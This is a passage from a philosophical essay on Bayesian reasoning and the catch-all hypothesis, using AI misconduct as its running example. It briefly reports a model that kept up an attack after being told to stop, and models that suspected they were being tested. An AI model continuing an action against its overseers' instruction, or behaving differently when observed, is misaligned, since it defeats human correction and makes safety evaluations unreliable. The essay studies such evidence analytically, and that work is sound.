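Comparing only named theories can leave out evidence that counts against one theory without favouring its rival. The dark lines that David Brewster found in the spectrum of sunlight are a clear example. Brewster admitted that no theory of light had explained and predicted as much as the wave theory. He still thought it false, partly because it required an invisible, weightless ether filling all of space. The lines gave him another reason, since he knew of nothing like them in the behaviour of sound. But he could not say how the particle theory would explain them either.

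Suppose a physicist of the 1830s gives the wave theory a prior of 0.6, the particle theory 0.3 and the catch-all 0.1, and thinks that the lines have a probability of one in a thousand on each of the named theories. The likelihood ratio between the named theories is one, so the wave theory remains twice as probable as the particle theory and the physicist goes on preferring it. But if the lines have a probability of 0.1 on the catch-all, the posteriors are about 0.06 for the wave theory, 0.03 for the particle theory and 0.92 for the catch-all. Salmon wrote that, with hindsight, the catch-all "was looking very strong at this point". His own rule does not reflect this, and he acknowledged that his equations rank existing theories on their present merits without assessing any of them individually.

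The same can happen in the running example. If the priors are 0.02 for H, 0.06 for R and 0.92 for the catch-all, and x is 0.5, the incident still moves the odds of H to R from 1:3 to 5:3, but the probability of H remains 0.02.

Checking whether the likelihoods on both named theories are very small does little to identify such cases. Any particular sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of less than one in 10^30, and one of those sequences has to occur. Significance tests, which are standard in many sciences, avoid this problem by using the probability of a result at least as far from what the hypothesis predicts as the one observed. With a fair coin, the number of heads in 100 tosses falls outside the range from 40 to 60 only about one time in twenty. A result of 63 heads therefore counts against the coin being fair, even if nobody has suggested an alternative explanation.

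The inspector with the contaminated test strips could have used such a test. Even for a careless kitchen, the probability of five positive dishes out of five was only one in 3,125, and no result could have been more extreme. A significance test would therefore have rejected both hypotheses before anyone suspected the strips. Mayo considers being able to test the assumptions behind a calculation a key advantage of significance tests over likelihood ratios. But such a test needs a definite probability for each possible result, and neither H nor R provides one for the behaviour of an AI agent.

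### How the choice of rival changes the verdict

The result of a comparison also depends on which rival a theory is compared with. Galileo's telescope showed that Venus goes through a wide range of phases, from a thin crescent to an almost full disc. Copernicus's theory entails this. Ptolemy's, in which everything circles the Earth, implies that Venus should always look like a crescent. In a third system, devised by the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, the Sun circles a stationary Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. This system entails both the phases of Venus and the absence of any shift in the stars.

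Suppose an astronomer thought there was a 5 percent chance that the stars are distant enough to hide the shift if Copernicus is right. The two observations together then have a probability of 0.05 on Copernicus's theory, zero on Ptolemy's and one on Tycho's. They are decisive evidence for Copernicus over Ptolemy, but they favor Tycho over Copernicus by twenty to one. Salmon thought Tycho's system was clearly the best available until Newton's mechanics arrived. An astronomer who made every comparison correctly would therefore have ended up preferring a system that wrongly held the Earth to be stationary.

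The fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism, as Mayo calls it, is to treat a theory's win over one rival as good evidence for the theory when the two do not cover all the possibilities. She illustrates it with swans. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the likelihood ratio favouring the hypothesis that 90 percent are white is infinite. The ratio is still infinite if only three of ten observed swans are white, but those observations favour a third hypothesis, that 30 percent of swans are white, over the 90 percent hypothesis by about 30,000 to one.

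If any rival is allowed, one can be found that beats almost any hypothesis. Barnard remarked in 1972 that there is always the rival "that things just had to turn out the way they actually did". This rival gives the evidence a probability of one, so after any 100 tosses of a coin it beats the hypothesis that the coin is fair by a likelihood ratio of more than 10^30 to one. Salmon's approach handles this better than likelihoodism does, because he can give such a contrived hypothesis a tiny prior. Mayo thinks that a tiny prior doesn't address the real problem. A hypothesis made to fit the data may be perfectly believable, but the data did not test it, because the method would have produced some well-fitting hypothesis whatever happened.

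In the AI example, the ratio of five to one holds only against R. If H is compared instead with the theory of a task-finishing bias that gets no stronger as models improve, the ratio depends on how well that theory predicts the incident. It is one if the bias theory predicts the incident as well as H does, and 1.8 to one against H if the bias theory gives the incident a probability of 0.9. In either case, the ratio between H and R is still five to one in favour of H. Reporting a ratio without naming the rival can therefore mislead readers. On a scale that many statisticians have adopted from the physicist Harold Jeffreys, a likelihood ratio between three and ten is "moderate evidence" for the favoured hypothesis. By that convention, the incident would be described as moderate evidence for H, with no mention of R.

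### Mayo's criticism of Salmon

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, credited Salmon with seeing that x is intractable, but argued that his solution puts too much weight on the priors. Once plausible scenarios have raised every likelihood to one, only judgements of prior plausibility remain. In the running example, the scenario for R gives 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06. If a similar scenario accounts for the likelihood on H, it gives 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10. The 5:3 verdict for H then comes entirely from judgements of prior plausibility.

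Mayo argued that if those judgements come from applying Bayes's theorem to earlier evidence, the calculation needs the probability of that evidence if the theory is false, which again depends on the catch-all. This part of her criticism seems too strong, because Salmon needs only the ratio of the two priors. He can get it by dividing the theorems for the earlier evidence in the same way, so that the catch-all cancels at each stage. But the first ratio in the chain cannot come from Bayes's theorem, and Salmon still has to explain where it does come from.

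He answered that priors are rough estimates of how often similar hypotheses have succeeded. Mayo asked what "similar" and "succeeded" mean, and for how long a hypothesis has to succeed. She added that even if 60 percent of similar hypotheses had succeeded, that would not tell her whether this one is correct. Deciding which hypotheses are similar is especially hard for H. It might belong with theories about machine learning, warnings about new technologies or theories about how minds acquire goals, and there is no reason to expect these classes to have the same success rate.

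Mayo would replace this frequency with how often experiments would come out as the hypothesis predicts. For example, biologists once wanted to know whether the dense bodies they saw in blood cells under a microscope were real or produced by the equipment. Nobody knows what proportion of similar claims have been true. But the same bodies appeared in the same arrangement under instruments that work by quite different physical processes, which would almost certainly not have happened if the equipment had created them.

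### Severe tests of narrow questions

Mayo builds her own account of evidence on this kind of argument. For her, a hypothesis passes a severe test if the result fits the hypothesis and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. Mayo (2010), in *Learning from Error*, gives the example of checking for weight gain after a trip. Several scales show no change, though all of them respond when she picks up a one-pound potato. A gain much bigger than a pound would almost certainly have registered, so the claim that she gained no more than that has passed a severe test.

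In statistical cases we can calculate the severity. In Mayo's example, 100 measurements of the temperature of a body of water, each with a standard deviation of 10 degrees Fahrenheit, have an average of 152, with a standard error of one degree. The claim that the true mean is above 151 has a severity of 0.84, which is the probability that the average would have been lower than 152 if the true mean were exactly 151. The severity is 0.98 for the claim that the mean is above 150, but only 0.16 for the claim that it is above 153, because a true mean of 153 would usually have produced an average higher than 152. A likelihood comparison could still make 153 look well supported, since an average of 152 is vastly more probable if the true mean is 153 than if it is, say, 100.

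These numbers are not probabilities of the claims, because a poor test can leave both a hypothesis and its denial with low severity, while their probabilities must add up to one.

Mayo avoids the catch-all by asking narrow questions. For example, the mean temperature is either above 150 degrees or it isn't, whatever theory explains it. She writes that in a severe test, "H is false" stands for a specific error that the test could detect, not for every other possible theory.

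Her main scientific example is general relativity. John Earman had objected in 1993 that when astronomers measured the bending of starlight by the Sun in 1919, nobody could rule out unexplored theories of gravity that predicted the same bending. Mayo agreed, and concluded that the theory as a whole had not passed a severe test. It was still the best-tested theory of gravity for the forty years after 1919, and physicists now regard most of that period as one of stagnation. In the 1960s and 1970s they invented many rival theories, all of which fitted the classic observations.

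Physicists made progress with a framework that describes a broad class of gravitational theories by ten numbers. One of these is how much mass curves space, which is 1 in general relativity. The bending of light depends on this number, and radio telescopes eventually measured the bending to within about 0.1 percent, compared with 10 or 20 percent in earlier experiments. Because the possible answers are the possible values of a number, the measurement constrains every theory in the class, including those nobody has thought of. A new theory that predicts the same value would not change the result, even if it explains gravity quite differently.

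Some questions about AI systems are narrow in this way. In AISI's replays of the July incident, Mythos 5 continued its attack in 3 of 25 samples after researchers added an explicit instruction to stop. Its true attack rate in that situation must lie between 0 and 100 percent. If the samples are independent, the claim that the rate is below 30 percent has a severity of 0.97, because a rate of 30 percent would very probably have produced more than three attacks. The claim that it is below 10 percent has a severity of only 0.24. Neither figure depends on x or any prior.

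Such results don't easily establish H. A larger study could measure whether rates of misconduct rise, fall or stay level as models become more capable, and these outcomes would again cover every possibility. If the rates rose, the study could give good evidence for H's claim that they rise. But H also attributes the misconduct to conflicting aims, and other causes might produce the same rise. On Mayo's account, the claim about conflicting aims would remain untested until someone devised an experiment that would probably show it to be wrong if the cause were something else.

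### What a comparativist can reply

The philosopher Alan Chalmers saw this caution as a flaw. He argued that scientists accept theories that fit a wide variety of unconnected phenomena, and that keeping only what has passed Mayo's tests would leave them with very low-level, heavily qualified statements. A theory always goes beyond the evidence, so it could be right about the experiments so far and wrong elsewhere. Someone who prefers comparisons can add that H is the claim people care about, and that a ratio of five to one against R is at least a result about H, unlike an attack rate in one replayed situation.

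Mayo (2021), in *Can Scientific Theories Be Warranted with Severity?*, answered that Chalmers was relying on a rigged alternative, a rival defined to fit the results of any test the theory passes. One can invent such a rival for every hypothesis, true or false, so anyone who took these rivals seriously would never accept a true hypothesis. In the weighing example, the rigged alternative is that the scales work on potatoes but go wrong whenever the weight is unknown. Mayo's reply is a good answer to a general sceptic but is less convincing for AI systems, because some of the models in AISI's replays suspected that they were being tested. Unlike scales, a model can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, so the possibility that it behaves differently in the two cases is a specific hypothesis that testers have to check.

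A likelihoodist can also deny committing the fallacy that Mayo describes, which is to treat the ratio as a verdict on one hypothesis. Royall used the ratio to measure what the data show about two hypotheses and refused to use it to test either one. Salmon noted that one can repeat the comparison for each pair of serious candidates, so a tester doesn't have to choose a single rival and can report how H fares against R, the task-finishing bias and any other proposed theory. Mayo's method involves choices too. She acknowledges that her two answers cover all the possibilities only within a statistical model, whose assumptions researchers have to check separately. The food inspector's question had just two answers, a careful kitchen or a careless one, but the assumption about the strips was wrong.

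These replies are fair within limits, but they defend the comparison by keeping its conclusion modest. Earman complained that a ratio does not supply the probabilities that ordinary decision theory requires, and comparing more rivals doesn't change that. If the winning theory is definite enough to be tested, a comparativist could add a significance test to check whether it fits the evidence at all. If the theory fails the test, the list of theories is probably incomplete. Even if it passes, a theory that nobody has thought of may fit just as well.

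## Giving the catch-all a probability

Anyone who wants to know the probability of H, and not only its odds against R, has to assign a probability to the catch-all, as they would to any other uncertain claim. Leonard Savage thought this was always possible in principle.

### Savage's "something else"

At a meeting of statisticians whose proceedings appeared in 1962, Barnard objected that no list of hypotheses is ever complete, and Savage proposed adding "something else" at the end. Savage conceded that the probability of a particular observation given "something else" was likely to be "particularly vague". The probability of "something else" itself might also be poorly defined, but he thought it was usually very small. He said the method would work as long as one could believe in good faith that "something else" was rather improbable. *G.A. Barnard* reprints the exchange.

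Savage's example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Asking for the melting point assumes that the metal has one, but it might turn straight into gas or behave like glass. Savage proposed calculating the probability of each possible melting point on the assumption that there is one. The calculation then doesn't require the probability that the metal has no melting point, or the likelihood of the thermometer reading if it has none.

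Barnard replied by asking for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Nobody knows it, because we can compute the probability of data only under a well-defined hypothesis. His question was about what we called x.

Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, called Barnard's objection a red herring. He held that a posterior describes only the hypotheses people have suggested, on the condition that nothing new turns out to be true. He could reserve a probability of ε for everything else and bring in a new hypothesis whenever somebody thought of one. Mathematicians use ε for very small quantities, but Barnard pointed out that Lindley's ε could be as large as 1: "Choice of letter has an emotional significance." He added that two experiments might each give a probability of one third while leaving out different alternatives, so the two figures need not be comparable. Lindley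 said he would bet at two to one on either. Barnard answered that this made sense only if Lindley knew that the condition was true. Egon Pearson remarked that people know at the start that such probabilities are conditional but forget it when they reach the answer.

In the running example, the size of ε determines how far the catch-all can lower the posterior of H. Assuming that either H or R is true, the posterior of H after the July 2026 incident is 0.625. The catch-all now gets a prior of ε, and H and R split the rest in the ratio 1:3, as before. If ε is 0.01, the posterior of H lies between 0.595 and 0.625 whatever x is, so Lindley's conditional answer is close to the full one. If ε is 0.5, the posterior can be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.625. Even when ε is tiny, the conditional answer can be far from the full one if the named theories make the evidence extremely improbable, as in Fitelson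 and Thomason's urn.

It is hard to honestly believe that the catch-all is improbable here, because H and R are two rough claims about a technology that its own developers understand poorly. We could add the theory of a constant task-finishing bias to the list, but we would still need a probability for the hypotheses we hadn't listed.

Researchers who study whether AI systems are conscious have faced the same problem. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a method that averages the judgements of several theories and viewpoints, weighted by how credible each one is. The average assumes that the list is complete, which the researchers acknowledge it is not. They considered reserving some probability for an "Unknown Theory X", but it was unclear how much to reserve or what the theory would predict about the systems. They suggested that broad viewpoints can cover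 many theories that nobody has formulated. For example, someone who thinks consciousness depends on undiscovered properties may take similarity to human biology as the best available sign of them.

### De Canson's defence of the catch-all

Chloé de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024) argues that the catch-all is a proposition like any other. Awareness growth means coming to consider a possibility one had not considered before. On the standard Bayesian account, the new possibility was already part of the catch-all and now splits off from it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic*, researchers discover a new disease, which gives doctors a possible cause of a patient's symptoms that they had previously covered with a phrase such as "some unknown disease". In the running example, someone who gives C a probability of 0.2 might assign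 0.05 of it to the theory of a constant task-finishing bias and leave 0.15 for the rest of C. The probabilities of H and R would stay the same.

Many philosophers reject this account because they think nobody can rationally decide how probable the catch-all is. De Canson reconstructed their argument as three premises:

- Catch-alls are unintelligible, because we do not know what they say.
- Unintelligible propositions are intractable, meaning that we have no principled way to give them a probability.
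- We should reject any method that requires intractable propositions.

If all three premises are true, we should reject any method that uses a catch-all. The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The reasoning behind that premise is that a claim's probability should depend on how the claim relates to the evidence, and we cannot work out that relation without knowing what the claim says.

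De Canson answered with two examples of people who know something useful about a proposition whose content they cannot describe. In the first, someone receives a wrapped book and can think of only two genres it might belong to, novels and poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think that the book is probably neither. In the second, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may be confident that the present ones will fail too.

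She also found the first premise hard to state precisely. If understanding a category means being able to list everything in it, nobody understands "novel". If it only means recognising an instance, the recipient does understand "neither a novel nor poetry". Named theories can be unintelligible too. If a physicist tells a layperson that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity, the layperson understands these no better than "some other theory", yet nobody would call them catch-alls.

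The third premise would rule out far more than catch-alls. A recipient who has never discussed books with the giver may have no idea whether a novel is more likely than poetry. Scientists can understand two theories well and still not know which one the evidence favours. Tractability comes in degrees, and rejecting every proposition that is hard to assess would leave little of the reasoning that Bayesians want to describe. H is also hard to assess, so critics who accept a prior of 0.2 for H but refuse any number for C need to explain why the first is so much easier to justify.

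De Canson's *On Algebra Relativisation* (2024) adds an argument about betting. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson had proposed that a person's probabilities should cover only the possibilities the person is aware of, so those probabilities must add up to one. Someone who can name only two film genres, thrillers and comedies, would then have to be certain that every film is one or the other, and under ordinary decision theory they should bet their life on it. But being unable to name a third genre is different from believing that there isn't one. By the same reasoning, someone who has heard only of H and R should not be certain that one of them is true. Steele and Stefánsson have since accepted a catch-all for people who suspect they have left something out. De Canson thinks the calculation should include one whenever a person's named possibilities do not cover everything they consider possible,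 even if they are not thinking about the gap.

These arguments refute the claim that a catch-all can never have a justified probability, but they do not show that every catch-all has one. De Canson claimed only to have answered the argument that critics actually give.

### Choosing a number

Her recipient has specific information about the giver. Without such information, it is less clear what probability to give the catch-all. Romanovskiy (2022), in the master's thesis *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, accepted that past failures can justify a high probability for the catch-all in fundamental science, but doubted that such grounds exist in every field. Historians, for example, still disagree about whether syphilis was native to Europe before the first outbreak there in the fifteenth century or came from the Americas. The fate of old theories of matter is no guide to the probability that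 every current account of the disease's origin is wrong. Theories about the aims of AI systems, like those in fundamental physics, refer to hidden causes, but they have no long record of their own.

One could instead try to find the catch-all's probability through bets. The philosopher Patrick Maher suggested that a person can have a view on whether the next theory in some field will be true, and bet on it before anyone has formulated it. Romanovskiy replied that hardly anyone has an opinion about the seventh theory from now, and that nobody knows how many theories the catch-all contains. This objection is not decisive, since one can bet on the catch-all as a whole without setting odds for each theory in it. His better objection is that a sensible person might refuse all such bets.

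There are also explicit rules for the probability of meeting something new. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studied a person who samples objects one at a time without knowing beforehand what kinds exist. After T draws that have produced k different kinds, the probability that the next draw is of a new kind is

(α × k + θ) / (T + θ)

The parameter θ reflects how strongly the person expected novelty at the start, and α reflects how much each new kind raises the expectation of more. Suppose investigators have traced ten incidents of AI misconduct to four causes. If α = 0 and θ = 1, the probability that the next incident has a new cause is 1/11, or 0.09. This rule goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan. If α is 0.5 instead, the probability is 3/11, or 0.27. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference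 comes entirely from the person's expectations, which Schipper showed how to infer from their choices.

The rule assumes that every draw comes from a similar process, which is doubtful when developers keep changing how they train their systems. The probability that the next incident has a new cause is also slightly different from the probability needed here, because the new cause could be a repairable fault, in which case R might still be true.

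Romanovskiy discussed John Earman's complaint that each new theory must get its probability from what is left of the catch-all, which keeps shrinking. If the catch-all starts at 0.2 and we give each new theory half of what is left, the first gets 0.1 and the tenth about 0.0002. Earman also noted that a new theory sometimes makes the old ones less credible, as Einstein's special relativity did to its competitors, whereas splitting the catch-all leaves the old theories' probabilities unchanged. We can avoid both problems by reconsidering all the probabilities when a new theory appears, but then the original number for the catch-all was only provisional.

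### From the catch-all's probability to x

Suppose the recipient of the book weighs the parcel and finds that it is four kilograms. The giver's taste is a reason to expect an unusual genre, but it is little help in estimating how heavy books of an unknown genre are. The recipient can therefore have a well-founded probability for the catch-all and still have no idea how probable a four-kilogram parcel is if the catch-all is true.

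De Canson recognised that Salmon, and Wenmackers and Romeijn, stressed this likelihood, but she answered that what we know about a catch-all is sometimes exactly what we need to relate it to our evidence. This is true in both her examples. A taste for experimental literature is more probable if the gift is something unusual than if it is an ordinary novel, and a long run of failed theories is more probable if scientists tend to miss the true one. In each case the evidence is about where the books or theories come from. AISI's finding is more like the weight of the parcel, and a good estimate of P(C) does not give us x.

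Romanovskiy, responding to an earlier version of de Canson's position, argued that the likelihood is harder to justify than the prior. In one of his examples, the hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant and the evidence is a positive test, so the likelihood on the alternative is the test's false positive rate. In the other, the hypothesis is the Standard Model, the current theory of fundamental particles, and the evidence is a rare particle decay at the Large Hadron Collider. The alternative then includes theories that nobody has formulated, and there is no record of how often the decay occurs if one of them is true.

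He also considered setting x equal to the average likelihood on the named theories, an idea that the philosopher Michael Strevens had raised and dismissed. In the running example, the average of 0.5 and 0.1 is 0.3, which would give H a posterior of 0.45. But if somebody then names a theory that gives the incident a probability of 0.9, the average rises to 0.5, even though only the list of theories has changed. New theories often give the evidence a very different probability than old ones did. For example, special relativity postulates that the speed of light is constant, so this is certain if the theory is true, while earlier theories gave it a lower probability.

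An average would be more reasonable if the named theories were a fair sample of all possible theories. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, gave reasons to doubt this for ideas about the future of AI. People tend to think of possibilities that interest them or that come up in their reading and conversations, and a wish to act may draw their attention to ideas that favour action. Undiscovered theories could therefore differ from the known ones in either direction. To correct for this, we would need to know how likely we were to think of each kind of theory, which is very hard to estimate.

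Physicists have tried asking whether some other viable new theory can explain each relevant piece of evidence, which is a narrower question. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) includes this hypothesis when estimating how credible it is that each known particle has an undiscovered partner of a certain kind. A similar step for the AISI incident would divide the catch-all into theories that explain the incident well and theories that do not. Suppose the incident has a probability of 0.9 under the first group and 0.1 under the second. If the first group has a quarter of the catch-all's probability, x is 0.3 and the posterior of H is 0.45. If it has three quarters, x is 0.7 and the posterior is 0.33. This makes the disagreement easier to discuss, because a credible new explanation is a reason to give the first group a larger share. But that share still depends partly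 on theories that nobody has stated.

A tester could also work backwards from the probability they think C should have after the incident to the value of x it implies. With priors of 0.2 for H, 0.6 for R and 0.2 for C, leaving C at 0.2 implies x = 0.2, and raising it to 0.5 implies x = 0.8. This is a useful way to check whether a person's judgements are consistent, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use Bayes's theorem to work out how far the incident should raise C.

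*Unintended Consequences* (2026) formally models an agent who knows that their beliefs may be incomplete. The agent assigns each action a probability of producing a surprise, and even assigns a value to learning something unforeseeable. They still cannot predict which observation would make them abandon their current view, because they don't know which theories they are missing; if they did, they could add them.

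### Solomonoff's universal prior

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a method that, in principle, includes those theories from the start. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) present it in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* as a combination of two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Ockham advised preferring the simplest. Solomonoff's method keeps all the consistent theories but gives simpler ones more weight.

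It treats all observations as one long string of zeros and ones, and a hypothesis as a computer program that calculates how probable any such string is. The complexity of a hypothesis h, written K(h), is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The prior weight of the hypothesis is

w(h) = 2^(−K(h))

Each extra bit halves the weight. A hypothesis that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Each weight equals the chance of producing a particular program of that length by tossing a coin for each bit. The programming language has to be one in which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, so the tosses can produce at most one program, and the weights add up to at most one.

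The probability of the evidence is then a sum over every computable hypothesis:

P(E) = Σ w(h) × P(E|h)

Every term has a definite likelihood, so there is no x left to estimate. The prior includes theories that no one has thought of, because their programs are among the possible strings of bits. A physicist who could have used this prior in the 1830s would have given some weight to the atomic physics that later explained Brewster's dark lines. The prior excludes only theories that no program can compute.

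A good theory can also recover quickly from a low starting weight. Twenty observations that each favour it by two to one over its rivals multiply its odds by about a million, which offsets 20 extra bits of complexity.

But nobody can carry out the sum. To find the shortest program for a hypothesis, we would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of them run for a very long time without giving an answer, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which programs will eventually finish. By running more programs for longer, we can get a total for P(E) that rises towards the true value, but it leaves out hypotheses we have not reached or whose programs have not finished. In practice, these hypotheses are a catch-all, and we still cannot compute how much they contribute to P(E).

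The weights also depend on the programming language. Translating from one general-purpose language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program. This stops mattering with enough data, but it can matter a great deal for a single incident. If changing the language makes H three bits shorter relative to R, the odds shift by a factor of eight, which is more than the factor of five from the incident.

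H is also a sentence about the aims of AI systems rather than a program, and a vast number of programs with different predictions are compatible with it. Someone would have to decide whether each program describes a world in which H is true before adding up the weights of those that do. Rathmanner and Hutter avoid this problem by concentrating on prediction, since good decisions depend on what will happen rather than on which model is right. Their approach suits someone forecasting incidents better than someone who wants to know whether H is true.

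Rathmanner and Hutter treat the full method as a gold standard and discuss practical approximations to it. One is the minimum description length principle, which chooses the model that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. Someone has to supply the models first, so a tester who applied the principle to the AISI incident would again be comparing H, R and whatever other theories people had written down.

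## Leaving the catch-all without a number

If the catch-all is left off the list because nobody can defend a number for it, the named hypotheses share all the probability, and any theory that someone thinks of later starts at zero. Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no evidence could then raise that theory's probability. Romanovskiy gave the example of general relativity, which physicists could never have come to believe if they had divided all their probability among older theories. Some philosophers therefore keep the catch-all on the list but refuse to give it a number.

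### Tempered personalism

Abner Shimony, who named the catch-all in 1970, was the first to leave it without a number. He started from personalism, the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief and has to obey only the rules of probability theory. Those rules allow someone to be certain that a fair-looking coin will land heads, as long as they give tails a probability of zero. Leonard Savage accepted that personalism "does not censure the neighbor whom we find superstitious or paranoid".

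A scientist who followed only these rules could give a competitor's theory such a low prior that no feasible experiment would lead to its acceptance. Shimony's "tempering condition" rules this out. He wrote in *Vindication* that a seriously proposed hypothesis should have a prior high enough to give it a chance of acceptance by the end of an investigation. He credited the idea to Harold Jeffreys, who stated it in 1939.

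The minimum prior a hypothesis needs depends on how strongly the investigation could support it. Suppose the results can favour the hypothesis over its named rivals by at most 100 to one, and researchers would accept it at a posterior of 0.9, or odds of nine to one. The prior odds must then be at least 0.09 to one, which is a probability of about 0.08. If the prior were one in a million, even the most favourable result would raise the probability to only about one in ten thousand.

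Shimony gave the catch-all no prior. In his view, probabilities hold only within a particular investigation, which sets up what he called "a kind of 'local' universe of discourse" (quoted in de Canson). A researcher who gives a theory a probability of 0.9 is comparing it with the other theories under investigation. Shimony kept the catch-all on the list to acknowledge that all the named theories may be false and to leave room for a new one.

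### Teller's objection

Only a few hypotheses can benefit from the tempering condition at once. If each needs a prior of 0.08, an investigation can include at most twelve, so a lot depends on which proposals count as serious.

The philosopher Paul Teller accepted the condition but complained that Shimony had never defined "seriously proposed" precisely. He also argued that wherever one draws the line, only experience can show whether serious proposals are more likely than the rest to come close to the truth. Shimony had tried to justify the condition without appealing to experience.

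Shimony answered the first complaint by saying that an exact definition would be arbitrary and that researchers already use a rough test. They ask whether the hypothesis arose in circumstances that have produced good ones before, for example after long immersion in the subject and study of earlier successes. He wanted to apply this test broadly, so that a proposal that met the standards of universities and professional societies could count even if its author had no credentials. He also expected the test to change as scientists learned more about how good ideas arise.

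He partly conceded the second objection. He agreed that experience has to help determine which proposals are serious, and that he had probably been wrong to separate this from the rest of his argument. But he denied that experience was enough. Most scientific theories are general claims that go beyond any finite body of data, so it takes an enormous extrapolation to conclude from the history of science that serious proposals tend to be nearer the truth. Anyone who accepted David Hume's standards for justifying extrapolation would have to reject it.

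Shimony filled this gap with a practical argument, which he called a vindication. If we want systematic knowledge of the world, we gain nothing by refusing to favour serious proposals, and we may lose our only chance of getting that knowledge.

This is a good reason to give H and R a fair hearing, but it would be just as good a reason if both were false. Shimony did not claim otherwise, and he accepted that scientists' methods and their picture of the world might one day fit together perfectly and still contain deep errors. The rough test is also harder to apply to theories about the aims of AI systems than to theories in physics, because researchers have had little time to learn which circumstances produce good hypotheses about AI.

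### The vocal and silent versions

Wenmackers and Romeijn turned Shimony's suggestion into explicit rules, in two versions. The "vocal" version uses symbols for the catch-all's unknown probabilities, while the "silent" version leaves them out of the calculation.

In the vocal version, the catch-all has a prior τ (the Greek letter tau), which is some number between 0 and 1, and a likelihood x. The named hypotheses share the remaining 1 − τ. For the food inspector, who at first considers only a careful kitchen and a careless one, equal priors are (1 − τ)/2 each. With the likelihoods already given for five positive dishes, 10^-10 and 3.2 × 10^-4,

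P(careless|E) = [(1 − τ)/2 × 3.2 × 10^-4] / [(1 − τ)/2 × (3.2 × 10^-4 + 10^-10) + τ × x]

This has no numerical value until someone supplies τ and x. But the odds between the two kitchens are still 3.2 million to one, because the unknown terms cancel, as they did for Salmon.

Another option is to try every value the unknowns could have. Suppose the inspector gives the catch-all a prior of only 0.01. The probability of a careless kitchen is then 0.9999997 if x is 0, but 0.016 if x is 1. If τ can also take any value, the probability ranges from almost zero to 0.9999997.

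A range like this is an imprecise probability, which philosophers use where no single number is justified. In *Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, the philosopher Henry Kyburg described the general method of applying Bayes's theorem separately to each probability assignment in a set and collecting the results. The statistician Ronald Fisher had rejected this because he thought the theorem required an exact prior. Kyburg considered it a natural extension that made it easier to believe Bayesian reasoning could apply widely in science.

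The silent version has no τ or x. Every probability is conditional on one of the named hypotheses being true. The inspector starts with 0.5 for each kitchen and ends with 0.9999997 for the careless one. Someone who had forgotten about the catch-all would get the same figure, but the silent inspector takes it to mean only that the kitchen is almost certainly careless if it is either careful or careless in the way the inspector assumed, and the strips work. This figure is also the top of the vocal version's range, where x is zero.

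Critics might object that neither version lets the inspector draw an unconditional conclusion about the kitchen. Wenmackers and Romeijn accepted this because they thought it was necessary to leave room for new theories. They thought an ordinary Bayesian, whose probabilities for the named hypotheses add up to one, is overconfident.

### Adding a hypothesis after the evidence

In the vocal version, the inspector who thinks of contaminated strips takes that hypothesis out of the catch-all and gives it a prior, as if it had been on the list before the first dish arrived. The catch-all keeps whatever is left of τ. If all three named hypotheses have equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, since they make five positive results certain.

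Adding a second rival hypothesis lowers the probability of a careless kitchen, among the named hypotheses, from 0.9999997 to about 0.0003, although the inspector has not tested another dish. The results that first supported the careless-kitchen hypothesis now count against it. The inspector also has to describe the evidence as five dishes that tested positive, rather than five infected dishes.

The inspector needs a retroactive prior because of a problem the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Once a Bayesian has updated on a piece of evidence, that evidence has probability one and can't change any other probability. The inspector had already updated on the five results before thinking of the strips. Going back to an earlier prior lets the results count for or against the new hypothesis.

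But the inspector now chooses that prior knowing how well the hypothesis fits. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggested relying on objective information where possible, such as how often strips are contaminated. In the silent version, the inspector can assign the new hypothesis a posterior directly. Wenmackers and Romeijn conceded that this leaves so much freedom that the evidence may play no part. They therefore recommended using the silent version while the list of hypotheses stays the same and switching to the vocal one when someone adds a hypothesis.

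In both versions the old hypotheses keep their ratios to one another. If the new hypothesis gets a share n of the probability of the named list, the inspector multiplies each old share by 1 − n. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø called this rule reverse Bayesianism. Bayesians keep the ratios among the remaining possibilities when they learn something that rules others out, and under this rule they also keep the ratios among the old possibilities when they become aware of a new one. Romanovskiy found the rule appealing because in both cases it changes a person's beliefs as little as possible.

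### Ever smaller priors

John Earman's complaint about the shrinking catch-all is a particular problem for followers of Shimony. A theory proposed late may start with too low a probability to have a chance of acceptance, and the tempering condition forbids this.

Wenmackers and Romeijn replied that the catch-all can run out of probability only if its probability, τ, has a definite value to begin with. They suggested thinking of τ as extremely close to one, and closer the humbler we are. Savage and Dennis Lindley had assumed the opposite, that the catch-all's probability was usually small.

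The drawback of this reply is that giving new theories fair priors commits a person to a minimum value of τ. When the inspector gives contaminated strips the same prior as each kind of kitchen, that prior is (1 − τ)/2. It can't be larger than τ, so τ must have been at least one third. For eight new theories to get the same prior as each of the original two, τ must have been at least 0.8, which leaves the original two with at most 0.1 each.

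In the running example, H had a prior of 0.2, R had 0.6, and the catch-all, C, had 0.2. One new theory as probable as H would take all of C's probability. Someone who expects several good new theories about AI misconduct must either start with lower priors for H and R or be prepared to reduce them later.

### When the old ratios should change

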